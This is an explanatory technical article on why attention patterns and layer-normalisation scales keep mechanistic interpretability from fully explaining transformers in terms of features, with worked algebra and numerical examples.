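# Attention and layer normalisation as obstacles to complete mechanistic explanations of transformers

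## Features, attention heads and normalisation: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its more ambitious practitioners want to rewrite a transformer's whole computation as interactions among a fairly small number of parts that a person can understand, for instance a part that responds to French text and raises the probability of French words. Attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers that each layer receives, make this difficult. Neither gives an output that splits cleanly into one contribution per part, so researchers usually hold both constant at the values they took on one particular input.

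### One transformer block

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. This vector, the token's embedding, starts off the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The stream passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entering a block, the block computes

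$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h\big(N(x_1),\dots,N(x_i)\big), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N(x_i')\big),$$

where $N$ is layer normalisation and the sum runs over the attention heads $h$ of the layer.

The block makes a normalised copy of the stream without changing the stream itself. The attention heads take the normalised copies at the current position and all earlier ones, and the block adds their outputs to the stream. The block then makes a normalised copy of the updated stream and passes it to the MLP, which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The block adds this output to the stream too. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives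 one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) base their approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact, treating the stream as a communication channel. They multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to see how much of the first layer's output the later one uses.

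Writing the residual stream as a sum of layer outputs shows what each layer wrote on a given input, but doesn't explain why it wrote that. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a network with no residual connections is also a "linear" sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the others. More importantly, adding a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up changes the output of every later layer, and the change is not a simple function of $v$, because the MLPs, the normalisation and the attention layers all respond nonlinearly.

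### Attention heads

Implementations usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

Write $y_i = N(x_i)$ for the normalised stream. Three learned matrices turn it into much shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long: a query $q_i = W_Q y_i$, a key $k_i = W_K y_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V y_i$. The head then computes

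$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score for query position $i$ and key position $j$, and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into the attention pattern $A$, which contains the weights the head gives to all key positions. These weights sum to one for each query. The matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values back to width $d$. An attention edge is a single query-key connection within one head.

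Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives a more revealing form:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{y_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, y_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, y_j .$$

$W_Q^{\top}W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from there. Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this division in one-layer models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current word affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but what the head writes once it attends there depends only on "keep".

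In deeper models, heads can use the output of heads in earlier layers. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally", and "Aunt" appears again some sentences later. A head in an earlier layer has stored, at the position of "Sally", the information that the previous word was "Aunt". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses its QK circuit to match that information against the current "Aunt" and attend to "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies "Sally", which raises the logit for that word.

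### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation centres and rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. For one stream vector $x$ with entries $x_1,\dots,x_d$ (the index now counts entries of the vector, no longer token positions), the standard version is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_c = g_c\,\frac{x_c - \mu}{\sigma} + b_c, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{c} x_c, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c} (x_c - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}\,.$$

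The mean $\mu$ does the centring, the standard deviation $\sigma$ does the rescaling, $g_c$ and $b_c$ are a learned gain and bias for each entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many recent models use a variant without the centring, RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_c = g_c\,\frac{x_c}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c} x_c^2 + \epsilon}\,.$$

The divisor, $\sigma$ or $r$, is the normalisation scale. It is the troublesome part because it depends on every entry of the vector, whereas we can fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices.

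Designers put normalisation into transformers to keep activations and gradients from becoming too large or too small during training, but it may serve another purpose in trained models. In many of them, the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports the same growth in an 18-layer research model from the AI company Anthropic. It also cites a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that a layer need not erase old information if it can write new information at a larger magnitude, because the next division by the scale then shrinks the old. If that is right, the scale carries out part of the computation, and a complete account of the model must explain it.

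### Features and the dictionaries that find them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features as the unit of explanation. A feature is a direction in activation space, found by training a dictionary, that is active on few inputs and that people can often label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the word more broadly to include curved and multi-dimensional structures, and lists cases that single directions describe badly. The narrower definition fits the methods below, which all look for directions.

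According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The features interfere slightly with each other, which does little harm as long as few are active at once. The hypothesis would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, since each neuron would contribute to many feature directions. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis, because such neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons for all its features, and dictionary methods can return interpretable features from models without superposition.

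The standard dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features. Given an activation $a$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ holds one activity level per feature and is much longer than $a$, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes activities towards zero. (Newer versions replace the ReLU or the penalty and keep the idea.)

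An SAE breaks up an activation without showing how the model computed it. Anyone who wants to trace one SAE feature to another across an MLP has to go through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this. It has the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that its features stand in for the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out what this buys. With normalisation left aside, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $w$ at the same position is

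$$z_u \,\big(f^{\mathrm{dec}}_u \cdot f^{\mathrm{enc}}_w\big),$$

where $z_u$ is the activity of the earlier feature, $f^{\mathrm{dec}}_u$ the direction it writes and $f^{\mathrm{enc}}_w$ the direction that the later feature detects. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed number that anyone can read off the weights, and it holds for every input. The gain seems to cost little in readability. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

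However, when the path between two features runs through an attention head, the formula has another factor, the attention weight $A_{ij}$. This weight changes with the prompt, and MLP transcoders do not explain it.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress in understanding them, though they had made rapid progress on attention heads. Attention is now the harder component to handle. An MLP maps one vector to another at a single position, so a sparse network can replace it outright. Attention has no equally established substitute, and Barez and colleagues call attention outputs the least studied of the usual sites for SAEs. Most feature-level work freezes both attention patterns and normalisation scales.

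### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is a copy of the model in which some layers are replaced by sparse, more interpretable substitutes. Ameisen and colleagues kept the original attention layers and built the rest of theirs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the largest set of features, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of the test prompts. That is a wide gap, even though the test was harder than average text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

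To close the gap on a single prompt, they measured the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction and added it back as a constant. They also froze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values the original model produced on that prompt. The resulting "local" replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold.

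From this they draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its main nodes are active features, with further nodes for token embeddings and output logits, and its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ sums over every path between the two through residual connections and OV circuits, with the frozen attention weights as multipliers. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

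The graph also includes error nodes, which hold the part of each activation that the features fail to reconstruct. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any explanation that reaches it stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a refusal to a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal came from. The graph's size is another difficulty, since about a hundred features are active at each token and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Even a pruned graph often keeps tens of thousands of them.

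### What a complete account would require

A complete feature-level account describes every step from input to output as interactions between features, without holding anything fixed or leaving anything in an error term. It has to derive attention patterns and normalisation scales from features, and the edges representing these interactions have to hold for any input. Ameisen and colleagues describe much the same goal, interpretable units connected by interpretable edges that are valid everywhere, as the "North Star" of circuit research. They state that their own graphs are valid only locally.

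A conditional account has to hold only for a single prompt with some quantities frozen, which is a much weaker requirement. Its exact match with the model doesn't show that it has the mechanism right, because the added constants absorb any errors in the features. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. A better test is to disturb the original model and the feature-based one in the same way and compare their responses. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs assigned to a feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching that feature off, so the graphs carry some information about the model. In a broader set of disturbances to the 18-layer model, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 one layer later (1 would mean the same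 direction) and matched less well in subsequent layers. For those broader tests the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so the figures leave out any error that comes from freezing attention. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that if a disturbance would have changed the normalisation scale, a calculation with the old scale no longer describes the disturbed model.

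The "Aunt Sally" text shows how much a frozen attention pattern can hide. Ameisen and colleagues gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and the resulting graph had edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the logit. The graph therefore attributes the prediction to the earlier occurrence of "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the reason the model attends to the earlier "Sally". They report that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

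## What the equations show about attention

Freezing an attention pattern keeps the part of a head that splits exactly into feature contributions and discards the rest. A little algebra locates the boundary. Take a dictionary that describes the normalised stream at every position $j$ as

$$y_j = \sum_u z_{u,j}\, f_u + b + e_j ,$$

where $z_{u,j}$ is the activity of feature $u$ at that position, $f_u$ is its direction, $b$ is the dictionary's bias (the same vector everywhere) and $e_j$ is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. Two abbreviations keep the formulas short: $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K / \sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$.

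### Head outputs and attention scores

With the attention pattern fixed, substituting the dictionary into the head's output gives

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \Big( \sum_u z_{u,j}\, W_{OV} f_u + W_{OV}\, b + W_{OV}\, e_j \Big).$$

Each feature at each key position has its own term, which is the feature's activity times a constant weight times a vector computable from the model's parameters. Doubling the activity doubles that term and doesn't change the others. Elhage and colleagues describe the same fact with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention patterns, then runs it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, its logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

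The attention score is more complicated because features enter it twice, through the query and through the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both sides as sums of features and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{u,w} z_{u,i}\, z_{w,j}\, f_u^{\top} M f_w + \sum_u z_{u,i}\, f_u^{\top} M b + \sum_w z_{w,j}\, b^{\top} M f_w + b^{\top} M b + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

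where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ collects every product that contains $e_i$ or $e_j$. The two sides are equal, with no approximation. (If the dictionary describes the stream before normalisation, the normalisation scales appear as extra factors.) The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query-side features when the key is fixed and linear in the key-side features when the query is fixed.

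In the first sum, the number $f_u^{\top} M f_w$ depends only on the weights, and the prompt determines the two activities. A term contributes to the score only when both features are active. Suppose one pair contributes 2 to a score and neither feature appears in any other term. Removing either feature lowers the score by 2, and so does removing both. So the score is a sum over pairs of features, and there is no equally natural way to write it as a sum over single features.

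The product of a query-side feature with the key-side bias is the same at every key position, so it doesn't affect attention, because the softmax ignores any constant added to all of a query's scores. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) uses this property to drop such terms from its formulas. Products of the query-side bias with key-side features do affect attention, because they raise or lower the scores of keys with certain features, whatever the query contains.

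An exact identity may not be a useful explanation, because the error terms can be large and a second dictionary trained on the same model would give a different list of terms with the same total.

### Rotary position embeddings

The formula so far leaves out word order. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position vector to the input just before computing queries and keys. This only adds terms to the expansion, which pair features with positions and positions with positions.

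The more common method today is the rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a vector in a plane, and rotates that vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product, the query's rotation and the key's rotation combine into one. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) gives the result, which in the present notation is

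$$s_{ij} = \frac{y_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, W_K\, y_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} ,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. In effect the head has a separate matrix $M$ for each distance. For any one query and key the expansion into feature pairs still holds exactly, and Kamath and colleagues note that their approach carries over. But the coefficient of a feature pair is now a function of distance, where before it was a single number.

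That function is a sum of cosines, one per plane. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) rewrites the score in polar coordinates, which gives each plane the contribution

$$|q|\,|k|\,\cos\big((j-i)\,\theta + \varphi_k - \varphi_q\big),$$

up to the constant $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$. Here $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the query's and key's parts in that plane, $\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_k$ are their angles before rotation, and $\theta$ is the plane's rotation speed. The angles come from the content of the two tokens and $(j-i)\theta$ comes from their distance, and both sit inside the same cosine. Position therefore multiplies the content match, a point that *Momentum Attention* (2026) also makes, and the score has no separate term for distance that one could set aside.

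In the standard setting, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. If the query and key parts of a feature pair point the same way in the fastest plane and the pair contributes 2 to the attention score at distance zero, it contributes about −1.98 at a distance of three tokens. In the slowest plane, the same pair would still contribute nearly 2 at a distance of hundreds of tokens. Rotation also makes the products of query-side features with the key-side bias vary with distance, so they no longer cancel in the softmax. Some models avoid part of the difficulty by rotating only some of the query and key entries. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the remaining entries match content in the same way at every distance.

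### Competition between positions

An attention head applies a softmax to its scores, and the denominator of the softmax includes the score of every position the query can attend to. Each attention weight therefore depends on the features at all of those positions, so a sum of terms for each score is not enough to explain the attention weights.

For example, two feature pairs might each add 2 to the score of one position, bringing it to 4, while the only other position the head can attend to has a score of 0. The first position then gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+1) = 0.982$. With only one of the pairs the weight is 0.881, and with neither it is 0.5. Removing either pair alone therefore lowers the weight by 0.101, but removing both lowers it by 0.482, more than twice the sum of the separate reductions.

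Now raise the competitor's score to 4 and change nothing else. The three weights become 0.5, 0.119 and 0.018. Removing one pair costs 0.381, and removing both again costs 0.482, so here the separate losses add up to much more than the joint loss. A long text has a similar effect, because many weak competitors together can outweigh one strong position:

| Competing positions | Both pairs | One pair | Neither pair |
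|---|---|---|---|
| One, with score 0 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| One, with score 4 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| A thousand, each with score 0 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The two feature pairs contribute the same amounts to the score in all three rows. Their effects differ because the positions compete for attention, and the two terms alone are not enough to determine which row applies.

Something does stay additive. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is the difference between their scores,

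$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik},$$

so each pair multiplies the odds against any single competitor by $e^2$, or about 7.4, in every row. If the question is why a head prefers one position to one particular other position, the feature pairs answer it exactly. However, the head averages values using the weights themselves, so this additivity is lost before anything reaches the residual stream. One could still share out the loss of 0.482 by averaging over the two orders of removal, which would credit each pair with 0.241. That is a convention for dividing credit, and neither removal on its own has an effect of that size.

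Using gradients doesn't solve the problem. A weight changes with its own score at the rate $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$, which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. In the first row the rate is 0.018, so a linear estimate predicts that removing both pairs lowers the weight by 0.07, when it actually falls by 0.482. In the second row the rate is 0.25, and the linear estimate takes the weight from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible. Elhage and colleagues warn that this could mislead gradient-based methods about induction heads. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient on its key is small, so these methods attribute little to the token before the attended one, even though the match with that token determines where the head attends.

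Competition between positions also means that explaining why a head attended to one position requires explaining why it attended less to the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of working with scores. Their expansion gives the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to identify which terms lowered a competing position's score.

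### Features that route and features that supply content

The weight then multiplies the value, so a feature at a key position can affect a head's output in two ways. It is part of the content that the head moves, and it helps determine how much the head moves from that position. Differentiating the output with respect to the activity of a feature $w$ at an earlier position $j$ separates the two:

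$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{head}_i}{\partial z_{w,j}} = A_{ij}\, W_{OV} f_w \;+\; A_{ij}\, \big(y_i^{\top} M f_w\big)\, \big(W_{OV}\, y_j - \mathrm{head}_i\big).$$

The first term is the content effect, the only one that remains when the attention pattern is frozen. The second is the routing effect, which is the amount by which the feature raises the score, times the difference between what position $j$ supplies and what the head already outputs. The routing effect is zero if all positions supply the same thing, and small if the head already gives nearly all its weight to $j$.

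Suppose the position with the two feature pairs has a value of 1 and its competitor has a value of 0, so that the head's output equals the attention weight on the first position. Suppose also that one feature at that position contributes half of the value and one of the two pairs. When the competitor's score is 0, removing the feature lowers the output from 0.982 to 0.440, a loss of 0.542. A calculation with the frozen pattern predicts a loss of 0.491, which is tolerably close. When the competitor's score is 4, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.060, a loss of 0.440, but the frozen calculation predicts a loss of only 0.25. Freezing seems fairly harmless when one position receives most of the attention, at least if only a single pair is removed, and is less accurate when the scores are close.

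If a head does not attend to the query position, features at that position have only a routing effect. They therefore have no graph edge through the head when the attention pattern is frozen, however much they matter. This is true of the features of the second "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" text.

### Attention heads that act as neurons

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that one attention head can do the job of one MLP neuron. The algebra therefore doesn't support a clean division in which attention only moves information and the MLPs do the real computation.

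Their construction needs a neuron with the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The head has queries, keys and values of length one, and each token may attend only to itself and to a special "bias token". The steps are short:

1. The weights give the token's score with itself the value 0 and its score with the bias token the value $-x$, where $x$ is the neuron's input.
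2. The softmax of these two scores gives the token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x}) = \sigma(x)$ on itself.
3. The token's own value is $x$ and the bias token's value is 0, so the weighted sum is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is the SiLU of $x$.
4. The output matrix writes this number to the residual stream in the direction that the neuron would have used.

An MLP layer with $\ell$ neurons thus becomes a sum of $\ell$ heads, and repeating this in every layer makes the whole transformer attention-only. The conversion is approximate for two other popular activation functions, GeLU and ReLU. The error for GeLU never exceeds about 0.02, and rescaling can make the error for ReLU arbitrarily small.

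The example works because the same quantity $x$ appears in both the score and the value, so the product of routing and content is nonlinear. In principle, freezing the attention patterns of such a converted transformer would turn every neuron into multiplication by a constant. Freezing the normalisation scales as well would make the entire model look linear on each prompt, and the explanation would leave out all of its nonlinearity.

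The proof establishes what attention can do, but gives little evidence of what trained heads do. Huben and Morris acknowledge that the conversion would add 49,152 heads to the 96 in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. It would probably slow the model down, since it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones and computes many scores that it then discards. It also restricts where tokens may attend in an unusual way. A model can imitate this restriction under the ordinary rule, which lets tokens attend to anything earlier, but this takes extra dimensions in the residual stream and very large weights. For GPT-2, they estimate that a sufficient weight size is above a billion, whereas the model's ordinary weights lie between −1 and 1.

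Huben and Morris had hoped that the result would let researchers apply attention methods to MLPs, which were harder to interpret at the time. GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but converting them into attention heads would produce about 500 times as many heads as the attention layers have.

### Chains of heads

A model with many layers raises a further difficulty, even with all patterns frozen. Information can pass through one head, then through another in a later layer, and so on. Elhage and colleagues make these routes explicit by "path expansion". In a model without MLPs or normalisation, each layer passes on its input plus the outputs of its heads, so two layers in succession compute

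$$\Big(1 + \sum_{h_2} h_2\Big)\Big(1 + \sum_{h_1} h_1\Big) = 1 + \sum_{h_1} h_1 + \sum_{h_2} h_2 + \sum_{h_1, h_2} h_2 h_1 ,$$

where each $h$ stands for the linear operation that a head performs once its pattern is fixed, and 1 stands for leaving the stream unchanged. The first term on the right is the direct path, on which a token passes through no head. The next two sums contain paths through one head. The last contains paths through two, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads. A virtual head has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own output-value matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For instance, if one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, their composition can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

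With 12 heads per layer, two layers have $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ paths. Dong and colleagues count $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads in a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. For a fixed $l$, this number grows only polynomially with depth (quadratically for pairs of heads, cubically for triples). The total over all lengths is $(1+H)^L$, which grows exponentially with depth, so 12 layers of 12 heads have about 23 trillion paths.

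MLPs break up these chains, since the expansion can't pass through their nonlinearity. But two features in an attribution graph can be many layers apart, and Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of head paths between them grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. The total effect takes little computation, because a single backward pass adds up all the paths without listing them. Ameisen and colleagues compute their graph edges this way. Finding which heads carried the effect takes much more computation. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one layer of heads.

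Earlier heads also affect where later heads attend. A second-layer head reads a stream that is the sum of the token embedding and the first layer's outputs, and this stream enters the attention score through both the query and the key. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 parts, so multiplying out gives 169 kinds of term. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head contributes to the query and K-composition when it contributes to the key. The match that directs an induction head's attention is a K-composition term.

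Two heads in a virtual head can be treated as one unit, because moving information twice is still moving information. Q- and K-composition cannot be simplified this way, because their terms contain the earlier heads' attention patterns. Each of those patterns is the softmax of another set of scores, which in deeper models contain still earlier patterns. Dong and colleagues separate a path into a product of weight matrices, which is the same for every input, and a product of attention patterns, which depends on the input. Path expansion therefore gives an exact sum only when the attention patterns have already been determined by other means.

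### Which terms matter in trained models

Most of the 23 trillion paths could be negligible in a trained model, and so could most of the feature pairs in an attention score. The equations show how many terms there are, but the size of each term depends on the learned weights.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads, the paths through two attention heads, matter in a trained two-layer model. They first ran the model and saved every attention pattern. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed and saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream in place of new ones, which allowed paths through at most one head. Each further run allowed paths through one more head, and the change in prediction loss between successive runs measured how much paths of that length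 contributed. Paths through two heads contributed little.

Dong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect short paths to dominate. They prove that in a network with only attention layers, without residual connections or MLPs, the vectors at all positions can converge extremely fast as depth increases, until heads can no longer distinguish between positions. This convergence is guaranteed only if the weights are fairly small and the inputs don't differ too much. The result is also hard to apply to real transformers, where each attention pattern on a long path is computed from a residual stream whose vectors have not converged. For example, a chain of heads that each attend sharply to the previous token copies information from further back without averaging it away.

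Their experiments are consistent with the theorem, though on a very small scale. They trained three six-layer networks with two or three heads per layer to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. They then made predictions from random samples of paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The test measures how well long paths predict on their own, which may differ from what they add to the short ones.

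Extending either result to large language models would be risky. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in those models, partly because a full head is poorly suited to small jobs such as checking the tense of a text, and composition provides many more units. They also often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back, possibly because virtual heads already do the latter.

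Their measurement also does not cover Q- and K-composition, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. An account of attention patterns needs these interactions most. The diagram originally published for the same two-layer model showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the underlying software library, and the corrected diagram shows more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

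## What the equations show about layer normalisation

The expansions into feature pairs and paths took the normalised copy of the residual stream as given. A complete explanation must also cover how the model computes that copy, and the hard part is explaining the division by the normalisation scale.

### Centring, gain and bias

Centring is a linear operation, because the mean is a fixed weighted sum of the entries. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing the part of the vector that points along the uniform direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Every layer reads the stream through a normalisation step, so no layer uses this direction, and adding 10 to every entry of the stream changes nothing that a later layer reads. We can therefore remove the direction in advance by centring the weights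 of everything that writes to the stream, which keeps the stream's mean at zero and makes the centring step redundant.

The gain $g$ and bias $b$ come after the division. Let $n$ be the centred and divided vector, and suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $a$. Then

$$W(g \odot n + b) + a = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\, n + (W b + a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with new weights and a new bias, and it gives the same output for every input. Researchers call this folding. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has a function for it. After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same operation, a division by the scale.

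The division in layer normalisation can't be folded into the neighbouring weights, because layer normalisation computes a new scale for every position of every text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with batch normalisation, an older technique that becomes a fixed linear map after training.

### What happens when one component is missing

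Suppose a stream with two entries, $(3, 4)$, is the sum of one layer's output $(3, 0)$ and another's $(0, 4)$. If we ignore the gain and the tiny constant $\epsilon$, RMSNorm divides the stream by the scale $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.536$ and outputs $(0.849, 1.131)$. Without the first layer's output, the stream is $(0, 4)$, the scale falls to 2.828, and RMSNorm outputs $(0, 1.414)$. The second coordinate of the normalised output grows by a quarter, even though the removed vector had a zero there.

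A calculation with the frozen scale divides $(0, 4)$ by the old 3.536 and gets $(0, 1.131)$. This is correct in the first coordinate but misses the change in the second. Freezing the scale does split the original output exactly, into $(0.849, 0)$ and $(0, 1.131)$, so it shows how much each part contributes to the output for that one input. It does not correctly predict what the model would do without one of the parts.

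For any component $c$ of a stream $x$, with scale $r$ before the removal and $r'$ after it, the full effect of removing $c$ is

$$\frac{x}{r} - \frac{x-c}{r'} = \frac{c}{r} + (x - c)\Big(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{r'}\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the frozen-scale answer. The second is the error, which is everything else in the stream multiplied by a number that depends on how much $c$ changed the scale. This resembles the routing effect in attention, where a feature changes how much other content counts, except that here all the other content changes by the same factor.

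The factor depends on how much of the stream $c$ makes up. If $c$ is perpendicular to the rest and accounts for a share $p$ of the stream's squared length, removing it multiplies the rest by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. In the example, $p$ is 0.36 and the factor is 1.25. A feature with a share of 1% gives a factor of only 1.005, which seems negligible, but researchers often remove many features at once. Removing fifty mutually perpendicular features with a share of 1% each enlarges the rest by 41%, whereas adding up the fifty separate effects would give only 25%.

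The error is easy to see in the last normalisation, just before the unembedding. Researchers often estimate a head's direct contribution to a logit with direct logit attribution, which divides the head's output by the recorded scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The alternative is to remove the head's output from the final stream and recompute the scale. Suppose the rest of the stream puts the logit for "Paris" 8 above the logit for "Rome", and the head wrote nothing relevant to either. If removing the head's output makes the scale 5% smaller, the gap grows to 8.4, yet direct logit attribution assigns the head no effect on the gap. Baroni and colleagues found that such discrepancies are large on average in GPT-2 Small.

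They also point out that the scale connects each component to almost every later component. An attribution graph that recomputed its scales would therefore have faint edges nearly everywhere, whereas researchers want a sparse graph.

The scale does have an exact expansion of its own. If the stream is a sum of components $c_k$, then

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k,l} c_k \cdot c_l ,$$

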